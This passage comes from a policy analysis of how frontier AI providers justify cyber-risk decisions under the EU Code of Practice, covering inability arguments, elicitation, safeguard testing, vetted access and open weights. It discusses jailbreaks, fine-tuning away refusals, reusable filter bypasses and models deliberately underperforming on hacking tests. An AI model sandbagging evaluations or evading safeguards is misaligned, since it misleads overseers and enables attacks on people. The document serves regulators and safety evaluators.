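4. The model failed the tasks.
5. If a model can't play its part in any of the scenarios, its risk is acceptable.

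Testers can observe only the model's failure. The other premises are judgements, and a provider that reports a low score without defending them has left out most of the argument. The fifth premise is easy to mistake for the conclusion.

How much a failed test should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model has a dangerous ability, and s the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Assume that a model without the ability always fails. The chance that a model has the ability even though it failed is then

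p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The following values are invented.

| Chance that the test reveals the ability (s) | Remaining doubt if p = 30% | Remaining doubt if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% |

Poor elicitation and badly chosen tasks both lower s. As models improve, p rises, so the same result on the same tasks can leave 8% doubt about last year's model but 23% about this year's. A provider therefore has to keep improving its tests to keep the argument as strong as it was.

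### Where the argument can break

Scenario lists usually fail because they leave scenarios out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, advises companies to specify the threat actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It then advises them to look for bottlenecks where a model's help would make a real difference to the attacker. A usable scenario under Measure 2.2 has to contain roughly the same information. But the advice concerns deliberate misuse, so an inability argument based on it alone wouldn't cover unprompted attacks, even if every test result were correct.

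A model's failure at a task is evidence against a risk scenario only if the scenario requires the ability that the task measures. Suppose a professional gang can do everything except write an exploit for one unfamiliar product. The gang doesn't need a model that can take over a whole network by itself, so the provider should test exploit writing separately. A model that fails a 32-step cyber range might well pass that test. Full-takeover tests suit scenarios in which beginners hand the whole job to the model. A provider therefore has to match tasks to each scenario, because a single test won't support the argument for all of them.

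In July 2026, Google showed that further work on a model can add significantly to its abilities. It fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap general model, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that, in a test without safety guardrails, the resulting model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, significantly outperformed both the ordinary 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash at finding critical vulnerabilities in very complex software such as Chrome and Safari. Google's CodeMender system also runs several copies of the model in parallel and combines their findings. According to Security Affairs' *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, this setup is competitive with the leading models on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

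A low score for the ordinary 3.5 Flash would therefore have understated what the same underlying model could do. This matters if the misusers in a scenario can fine-tune the model. Criminals who can reach a model only through an online service usually can't retrain it freely, so the ordinary score may be fair for a scenario about them. It isn't fair if the scenario involves someone stealing the parameters, or if anyone can download them. Appendix 3.2 sets the misusers' skill at elicitation as the minimum for evaluations, and the Code's glossary goes further, describing elicitation as a way to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained".

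Refusals can also look like inability. In a comparison on Chrome's code, Google DeepMind notes that competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 refused the tasks. A score of zero for such a model would reflect its safeguards, and an attacker who bypassed them might find the model quite capable.

Outsiders can check what developers publish about their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with Appendix 3.2, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recorded techniques such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. Such techniques are useful, but the inability argument also needs evidence that results had stopped improving when testing ended.

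Even when scenarios, tasks and elicitation are all sound, a model's failure may prove little, since ten failed runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Developers also usually set a pass mark above zero, and a model that scores just below it has most of the ability in question.

An inability argument must also show that the model's inability makes its risk acceptable. A model that can't do what a tier describes may still cause harm below that tier, like the invented model that made no attacker more successful but tripled the number of groups attacking hospitals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* illustrates the inability argument with a set of capability "red lines", but expressly does not claim that a case built this way would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

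A claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous also depends on the setting in which it is used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a definition of a safety case as showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and a nuclear reactor has one purpose and one site. Because a general-purpose model has no single purpose or site, its provider needs to specify the tools, computing budget and kind of user for which the claim holds.

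### From "below the threshold" to "cannot rule out"

In 2025, the public sometimes saw a developer's reasons only after the release. British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). They also complained that the model card was minimal, lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and left unclear whether government bodies had taken part in the testing. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Both accounts of the testing could be true, but outsiders need the results to assess a claim that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

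OpenAI became less able to make this argument as its models improved. In December 2025 it was preparing for models to reach "High" capability, which suggests that it still regarded its existing models as below that level. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", so it could argue only that the model was below "Critical". In August 2026 it gave up that argument too for Astra, because it couldn't rule out "Critical" capability.

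A developer using the inability argument in its usual form treats a model as below the threshold until a test shows otherwise. "Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof, so a developer taking this precautionary approach treats the model as above the threshold until the tests are good enough to show that it isn't. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because the developer's starting assumption then stands.

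This argument is harder to make for Anthropic's strongest models. After Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in April 2026, Anthropic could hardly claim that the model was unable to carry out a long, multi-step intrusion, though it could still argue about how the model would do against active defenders.

xAI published a cyber assessment in the same month. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers cybersecurity among the model's dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the expected use of a model, so a claim that Grok 4.20 lacks a cyber ability has to cover both modes. Several agents may complete an attack that one agent would abandon.

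Google DeepMind still uses the argument, but in a more qualified form. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A 2025 version also provides for "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to show that a model may be approaching a CCL. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, and mitigations remained active.

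The simplest form of the inability argument is that the model failed an easy test. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the warning line, so Google had to base its conclusion on a closer assessment of what the model still couldn't do. That conclusion may well be correct, since the warning line is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. But it depends more on expert judgement than one based on a failed test, so the evidence for that judgement needs to be better.

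On 17 April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to its Frontier Safety Framework in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that TCLs trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In July, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash with enhanced safeguards against misuse for cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). These safeguards alone don't show that 3.6 Flash had reached the cyber CCL, because Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies mitigations before models reach CCLs.

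| Model | Cyber result or rating | Inability argument still available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Below the CCL |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "High" | Below "Critical" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Took over an undefended test network in 3 of 10 attempts | At most, that active defenders would stop it |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | "Critical" | None under OpenAI's published levels |

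A provider can therefore rely on safeguards for one capability level and on the model's inability to reach the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI needed safeguards suited to "High" and a convincing argument that the model had not reached "Critical". The model's failure to take over the Zero Energy range supports that argument.

### A public report read against Measures 7.2 and 7.3

A provider making an inability argument must do more than state that its model is below a threshold. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how the provider decided to proceed. Measure 7.3 requires the supporting evidence.

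For a model in the position of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the justification would have to explain which results set off the alert and which missing abilities kept the model below the CCL. The margin would show how far below the CCL it was after allowing for better elicitation and later improvements. The justification could foreseeably fail for a version fine-tuned for security work, since Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber shows how much capability that can add. The provider could state that the justification lapses as soon as any version takes over a named cyber range in more than 1 of 20 runs. That figure is invented, but anyone with the test results could check such a condition. "A material increase in capability" would be too vague, because the provider could always dispute whether the increase was material.

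Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A Model Report would also need to describe how the decision on this model was made and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) shows how the company now organises its evidence on a newer model. The cyber section takes up about seven pages, against twelve for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The table compares DeepMind's headings with the Code's requirements to show where the evidence belongs, but it doesn't grade the evidence or show whether Argon is below the cyber CCL.

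| The Code requires | Heading in the cyber section | What an inability argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed justification (7.2) | "CCL Assessment" and "Conclusions" | Reasons why the results place the model below the level |
| Safety margin (7.2) | None of its own | The distance to the level and the allowance for error and later gains |
| Conditions for failure (7.2) | None of its own | Events or scores that an outsider could check |
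| Risk modelling and estimates (7.3) | "Threat Models" | The probability and severity of harm as well as the scenarios |
| Human baselines, where applicable (7.3) | None of its own | How skilled people do on the same tasks, and how long they take |
| Elicitation (7.3) | "Elicitation" | Tools, budgets and attempts, and whether results had levelled off |
| Five random samples per relevant evaluation (7.3) | None of its own | Inputs and outputs from actual runs |
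| Available external reports (7.4) | "Independent External Safety Testing" | The evaluators' own findings |

A report can cover a topic without giving it its own heading. Human baselines, for instance, would fit under "CCL Assessment". A gap in a public report also doesn't prove a breach of the Code, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory removes from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Model Report sent to the AI Office can be far more detailed, and the signatory may redact it only where national security law requires.

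The random samples, for example, should stay out of the public version. One attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, so the records of five attempts would be enormous, and publishing successful ones would help attackers. But the samples are among the most useful items in the report for the AI Office, because they may show that a model failed because a tool crashed or that it stopped one command short of success. The AI Office can also ask for more samples, which makes it harder for a provider to rely on a few that happen to look reassuring.

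Risk estimates are likely to be a weaker point. In its section on CBRN risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little historical and empirical data. Google still uses them to gauge roughly how large the harm could be and to prioritise scenarios. This is a sensible use of rough numbers, but Measure 7.3 also requires providers to include the estimates in the Model Report as part of the justification of the risks. A provider that took the same approach to cyber offence would still have to explain why the estimated harm is acceptable, which a ranking of scenarios doesn't do.

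The Argon report's cyber section also lacks two headings that appear in other sections. The first is "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which is in the CBRN section. Google may discuss this subject under "Elicitation" in the cyber section, and it should, because deliberately failing a hacking test undermines an inability argument as much as deliberately failing a biology test. The second is the heading for TCLs, which is in the CBRN and loss-of-control sections. If Google has set no tracked level for cyber, its cyber assessment has fewer defined steps before the CCL.

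The Argon report also has a chapter on how well misuse safeguards detect cyber misuse and resist attempts to bypass them. Safeguards add a second layer of protection, but they can make it unclear what the provider is relying on. A provider might use its safeguards to excuse thin capability tests, and the model's limited ability to excuse thin safeguard tests.

Measure 7.3 requires a comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk from the fully elicited model, which can be used to check whether the provider's case rests on the model's inability or on its safeguards. If the model lacks the ability, the two risks should be close, because the safeguards have little to prevent. If expected harm is EUR 20 million a year with mitigations and EUR 400 million a year for the fully elicited model, the provider is relying on its safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough tests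 of safeguards the more the acceptance decision depends on them, and calling such a case an inability argument would let the provider avoid those tests.

### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider can skip some of this work if its new model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe. Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls the new model "similarly safe or safer" and the older one a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify on cyber offence but still need a full assessment for harmful manipulation.

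To serve as a reference, the older model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. The provider must know enough about the model. Under the Code, this is assumed for the provider's own models, and can be assumed for another company's model if the provider has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risk is unacceptable.

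The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for it.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

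A model that qualifies as similarly safe for cyber offence doesn't need an independent external evaluation of that risk, and the provider doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release to study it. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months. The Code doesn't require providers to publish a summary for similarly safe models either. The provider still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. The sample framework by METR (2025) gives this comparison its own section, which is sensible because the comparison can exempt a provider from several requirements.

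A model can be "similarly safe" to another and still be capable of serious cyberattacks. A provider might accept a model at its highest cyber tier because the safeguards are strong, then use it as the reference for a second model with the same scores and safeguards. The second model could carry out attacks just as well as the first, and the provider would be relying on the first model's safety argument, including any mistakes in it.

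The benchmark condition can also fail to detect an increase in ability. If the reference model solved every task in a benchmark, its successor can't score higher, however much better it is at hacking. Scores on small benchmarks also vary by chance. On 40 tasks, two equally good models that each solve half on average will differ by more than 11 points about a third of the time, if their results are independent. The same variation can hide a real improvement. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for such measurement errors, so a provider can't meet the condition just by comparing two scores.

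Small steps can add up even if every comparison is accurate. In the invented hospital example, suppose a first model leaves the success rate at 5% and expected harm at EUR 200 million a year. Each of ten successors then raises the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, which adds EUR 12 million to expected annual harm. A provider might call each increase immaterial. After ten steps, the success rate is 8% and expected annual harm is EUR 320 million, although no model was much more dangerous than the one before it.

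This can happen only if a model cleared by comparison can become the reference for the next one. Appendix 2 does not expressly settle the question, but the better reading is that it can't, because such a model has not completed the full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the provider must find another within six months or complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" process for the models that relied on it, which implies that those models had not yet completed the full process. A provider could argue that they had, because the exemptions are part of it. On the better reading, the provider has to compare each new version with the last fully assessed model or with one from before July 2025. In the hospital example, the tenth successor would then show an increase of EUR 120 million, not EUR 12 million. The AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence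 of guidance.

The six-month period is generous for cyber offence, given that OpenAI went from preparing for "High" to releasing a "Critical" model in less than nine months. A provider whose reference model turns out to be unsafe should immediately reassess the models that depend on it, starting with the most capable.

### How the voluntary argument compares with the Code

Under both the Code and the voluntary policies, the core of the argument is to describe how the harm could happen, choose tests, elicit the model's capabilities and compare the results with a defined level. Google DeepMind says that Google's framework also includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which correspond closely to the decision that Measure 4.1 requires. A signatory can therefore reuse most of its voluntary assessment in the Model Report.

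When providers make this argument voluntarily, they may stop at the capability threshold. The Code also requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, judge all systemic risks together, and commit in advance to conditions under which their argument would fail. It requires independent testing, with only two exceptions. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they have given it an interim report with their reasons for proceeding. The lawmakers' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a much looser public commitment.

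The voluntary work is more demanding in other respects. *Safety case template for frontier AI* requires a developer to connect each claim to its evidence, while a signatory could satisfy the wording of Measure 7.2 with a long justification that never separates its premises. The AI Office could reasonably ask signatories to separate them, since this makes a weak premise much easier to find. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes further practices from safety-critical industries, including assessing how much confidence an argument deserves. The Code requires signatories to explain some uncertainties, but not to state their overall confidence in the conclusion.

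OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule also goes beyond the Code's explicit text. The Code's safety margin can lead to the same result only if the provider makes it wide enough. A provider with a narrow margin could treat a model that might have reached the tier as below it and still claim to have followed Measure 4.1.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, tells firms to weigh a model's benefits to defenders because many cyber abilities serve both attack and defence. These benefits can be a good reason to release a model, but they do not belong in an argument that it is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that helps defenders find flaws evidently has some of the ability that attackers want. A provider that relies on these benefits should therefore estimate them separately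 and show the risk before and after subtracting them.

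## Accepting a capable model because of its safeguards

Once a provider can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it must show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as far as necessary. It must also add safeguards or stronger security, then identify, analyse and judge the risk again before it proceeds.

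California's frontier AI law is looser. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the law requires developers to review whether their mitigations are adequate when they decide to deploy a model, but does not explicitly forbid them to release one with catastrophic risks.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This includes jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and fine-tuning that removes the refusals. The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The provider must also consider its release strategy, because an output filter works only while the model runs on servers the provider controls.

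The more a provider relies on safeguards in its decision to accept a model, the more thoroughly it must test them. Under Appendix 3.3, it must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical", nearly the whole case for release depends on safeguards, so they need at least as much testing as the model's hacking ability.

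### How much the safeguards must prevent

The required comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the fully elicited model can also show how good the safeguards need to be. Let B be the expected annual harm without the model, H the harm with the fully elicited model and no safeguards, and L the most the provider accepts. The safeguards must then prevent at least this share of the added harm:

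e = 1 − (L − B) / (H − B)

In the invented hospital example, B is EUR 200 million, H is EUR 960 million and L is EUR 500 million, so e is about 61%. If a successor model added twice as much harm, the safeguards would have to prevent about 80% of it. A provider that keeps the same safeguards from one model to the next can therefore exceed its limit even if the safeguards work as well as before. The safety margin raises the required share further.

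Estimates of the model's capabilities and of its safeguards' strength have to assume the same attackers. If a provider elicits the model's capabilities as a professional gang would but tests its filters only against curious amateurs, the safeguards will look better than they are.

### What a safeguard test has to measure

A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests can prevent much less than 95% of the harm, because attackers can retry. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Banning accounts after a few suspicious requests makes retrying harder, so a provider should test the filter and the bans together.

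Multiplying a filter's miss rate across the steps of a long attack can make the filter look safer than it is. Suppose an attack takes ten harmful requests and the filter misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, an attacker who tries each request once succeeds in about one in ten million attacks. But a bypass that works every time lets all ten requests through. Testers should look for reusable bypasses and report how long skilled people searched for them, as well as the percentage of requests the filter blocked.

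The wording of a request matters too. In Emmerson and colleagues' public tool, worst-case scores are much lower than average scores, which suggests that rewording a request can weaken safeguards. The worst-case scores are more relevant to Appendix 3.3 because an attacker will use whichever wording works. The test is still mild, since a few automatic rewordings test safeguards less thoroughly than weeks of work by an expert would.

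A test should also count false alarms, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Suppose a service receives a million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged requests will be malicious. Refusing every flagged request would block a lot of legitimate security work. A recital of the Code encourages more precise methods that leave a model's beneficial abilities intact.

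### The releases of 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and instead gave access through Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* describes the project as a coalition of over forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, which may use the model only for defence.

Limiting access to vetted users is among the Code's examples of safeguards, and a provider has to test it like any other. It can fail if someone steals an account or a vetted organisation's employee misuses one. If each of 40 organisations had a 1% chance of such a failure in a year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 33%. Because small risks add up in this way, a provider should monitor vetted users too and shouldn't treat vetting as proof that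 every request is harmless.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and kept Mythos 5 for approved partners. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model suits a filter with many false alarms, since legitimate users still get an answer. It also brings back an inability argument on a smaller scale, because the provider has to show that the weaker model can't give dangerous help with the requests it receives. The provider also has to show that the filter catches nearly all the requests that would be dangerous for the stronger model to answer.

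*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails. Under the Code's glossary, an assessment covers all versions of a model that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore can't limit its assessment to the version with the best filters.

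CEPS reports that three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak. A successful jailbreak isn't enough to show that the remaining risk is unacceptable. That also depends on whether the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities, whether other people could reuse it and how fast Anthropic could close it. If the jailbreak defeated only the public version's filters, it was a weak reason to cut off vetted partners, whose access didn't depend on those filters.

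In May, OpenAI was sharing its specialised cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office, businesses and governments, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure that European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were properly defended, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with cyber safeguards.

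Both companies limited who could use their specialised or least restricted cyber models, and relied more on controlling the answers of their widely released models. Limiting access depends mainly on vetting users and securing accounts, while controlling answers depends mainly on filters, so the AI Office can learn little about one safeguard by testing the other.

### Whether limited access puts a model on the EU market

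A model is placed on the EU market when its provider first makes it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Freshfields, another law firm, lists the Commission's examples, which include access through an API (a connection for other software), a cloud service and a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. None of these requires an offer to the general public. Measure 4.2 of the Code supports the same reading, because it treats restricting a model's availability on the market as an alternative to keeping it off the market. A provider that supplies even a few European customers has therefore probably placed its model on the EU market.

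Mythos Preview was a harder case in April, when the partners were, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, mainly American. CMS found it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But this exclusion fits Glasswing poorly, because its members were using the model to secure critical software, which is practical use as well as testing.

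Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a case for applying the Act once an AI system's output is used in the EU, even if the system runs elsewhere. The Act might then cover Mythos if a European company received a vulnerability report it had written. But this rule concerns AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic had to assess Mythos Preview under Article 55.

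The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that even a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market, if what the company supplies to others depends on it. The underlying guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under current guidance, the market rules very likely cover a model that a European bank uses under a vetted-access contract, but may well not cover one with no European users or customers.

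Some duties start before the Model Report is due. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's computing threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will do so. A signatory has also agreed not to continue developing or using a model whose risk is unacceptable. That commitment still applies if the signatory keeps the model from European customers, although doing so may postpone the Model Report.

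### What access Europe obtained

European authorities obtained access late and on terms that the companies largely controlled:

- **April:** Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, had talks with Anthropic but could not test Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute could.
- **May:** The AI Office had also held talks without obtaining access. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, as LaCasse wrote.
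- **June:** Anthropic was going to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure access, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported, and on how far the company's own access to EU systems would extend.
- **September:** ENISA was testing Mythos 5, an EU spokesman confirmed in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

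Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also had access to GPT-6 Astra. This access helps Europe prepare its defences, but it doesn't replace a regulator's examination. ENISA doesn't supervise the providers of these models, and an agency that tests what a model can find in software may never test whether the public version's filters can be bypassed.

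Another weakness is that Europe had no say in the American order. On 14 June, the Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The controls were temporary, but a hospital that depended on such a model for its defence would have lost it overnight.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, responds to both problems. It criticises providers' access programmes because they are often unclear about who can get access and how. The Commission and ENISA are to write a "European Blueprint" with criteria for granting access to public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. The Blueprint, due in the last quarter of 2026, should also set security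 conditions for participants and include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

The Blueprint will be guidance and create no new duties for providers. It could still make the case for limited access easier to check, because the AI Office could compare a provider's vetting with published criteria. But it can't guarantee that a provider will admit a European applicant, and an American export order would override any offer of access. The plan therefore also provides for European models and mentions joint procurement as a possible way to get access to foreign ones.

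ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will also set up a secure platform, due in late 2026, for testing how well AI models work in cybersecurity. Participants will use their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. That work needs a separate European evaluation capacity, which the plan schedules for 2027. This capacity will also examine how well safeguards work.

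### The argument that similar models are already available

A provider might accept that its model is capable of serious attacks but argue that the model adds little risk, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The Act gives this argument some support, since a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. The Code lists market analyses of other models' capabilities as a source of information, and it doesn't require a provider to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

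Evidence also suggests that other models are close behind. CEPS reports that the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences. AI agents' success rates on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, even excluding Mythos. If criminals already have an equivalent model, withholding another one mainly inconveniences legitimate users.

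This is a good reason to estimate the risk against a realistic baseline, but it doesn't make a risk acceptable under the Code. Under Appendix 2, a provider that wants to rely on another model's safety has to show that its own model is similarly safe or safer. A competitor's dangerous model can't serve as the reference, and a provider will rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it, even if it is safe.

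The argument also fails if every provider uses it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and expected harm to hospitals is EUR 200 million a year with neither model available, EUR 960 million with one and EUR 980 million with both. Each company can truthfully say its model adds only EUR 20 million when the other's is already available, but together the two models add EUR 780 million. If each company accepts its own risk on this basis, neither takes responsibility for most of the added harm.

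Models with similar scores may also differ greatly in ability. Arena doesn't measure hacking, and agents solve 96% of Cybench, so it can no longer separate the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra took it over in every completed run. A model that only vetted organisations can use is hardly available to criminals, so its existence is a weak reason to release a similar one to everybody.

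The argument is strongest for a model that is clearly weaker at hacking than one people can already download, because nobody can take the stronger model back. Even then, the Code's exemption covers only security against theft. The provider still has to explain why its own model doesn't make attacks easier, for example by being much cheaper to run.

### The argument that defenders benefit more

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Glasswing was meant to fix such flaws before comparable models became widespread, and each repair protects users against every attacker who would have exploited the flaw. The Code lists the offence-defence balance among the sources of systemic risk, so a provider may reasonably include these repairs in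 its risk estimate.

Suppose, in the hospital example, that defenders use the model to fix enough flaws to cut the success rate of all attacks by a fifth. The result depends on who else can use it:

| Invented case | Criminal groups | Success rate | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 5% | EUR 200m |
| Released to all without safeguards, no gain for defenders | 120 | 8% | EUR 960m |
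| Released to all without safeguards, defenders benefit | 120 | 6.4% | EUR 768m |
| Available only to defenders | 40 | 4% | EUR 160m |

If the provider releases the model to everyone, the defenders' work prevents EUR 192 million of harm, but total harm is still almost four times what it would be without the model. Defenders would have to cut the success rate by 79% to bring harm back to EUR 200 million. If only defenders have access, harm falls below that level. Even if limited access reached fewer hospitals and achieved only half the reduction, expected harm would be EUR 180 million.

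The benefit to defenders is therefore a strong argument for limited access but a weak one for general release without safeguards. It can also support general release with good safeguards. If the safeguards prevented 90% of the added harm and defenders then reduced the remaining total by a fifth, expected harm would be about EUR 221 million. The provider would have to show that its filters still let defenders do the work that produces this reduction.

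Benefits also take time. The European Commission warns in its plan that AI is improving faster at finding vulnerabilities than at repairing them, which currently gives attackers a structural advantage. Someone has to write each repair, and then hospitals and power companies have to install it. According to an industry report cited in the plan, about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability. To speed up repairs, the Commission plans a competition for AI systems that help security teams fix flaws, and ENISA will run a pilot that matches important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide staff or AI tools.

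CEPS asks who counts as a defender, since Glasswing's early members included some of the world's largest technology companies. These companies' repairs also protect people who use their products, but a small hospital with old or unusual software may gain nothing. A provider should therefore count only repairs that are likely to reach the victims in its scenarios, and only from the date they are likely to be in place.

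Less capable models can also do some of this work. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully patching their software with models less sophisticated than Mythos. A provider that calls its model's added risk small because similar models exist must also count only the benefits its model adds to what those models already provide.

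### Why open weights are different

When a provider publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run the model without its filters and can try to train away its refusals. The provider can no longer monitor use, ban an account or send a dangerous request to a weaker model. Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but neither works once thousands of people have copied the weights.

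For an open-weight model, the risk with safeguards is therefore close to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hospital example, that risk is EUR 960 million a year against a limit of EUR 500 million, so the provider could not acceptably publish the weights. To do so, it would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after fine-tuning. Cleaning the training data may help, because teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is harder than removing a refusal, but the provider has to test this against attackers who have their own data.

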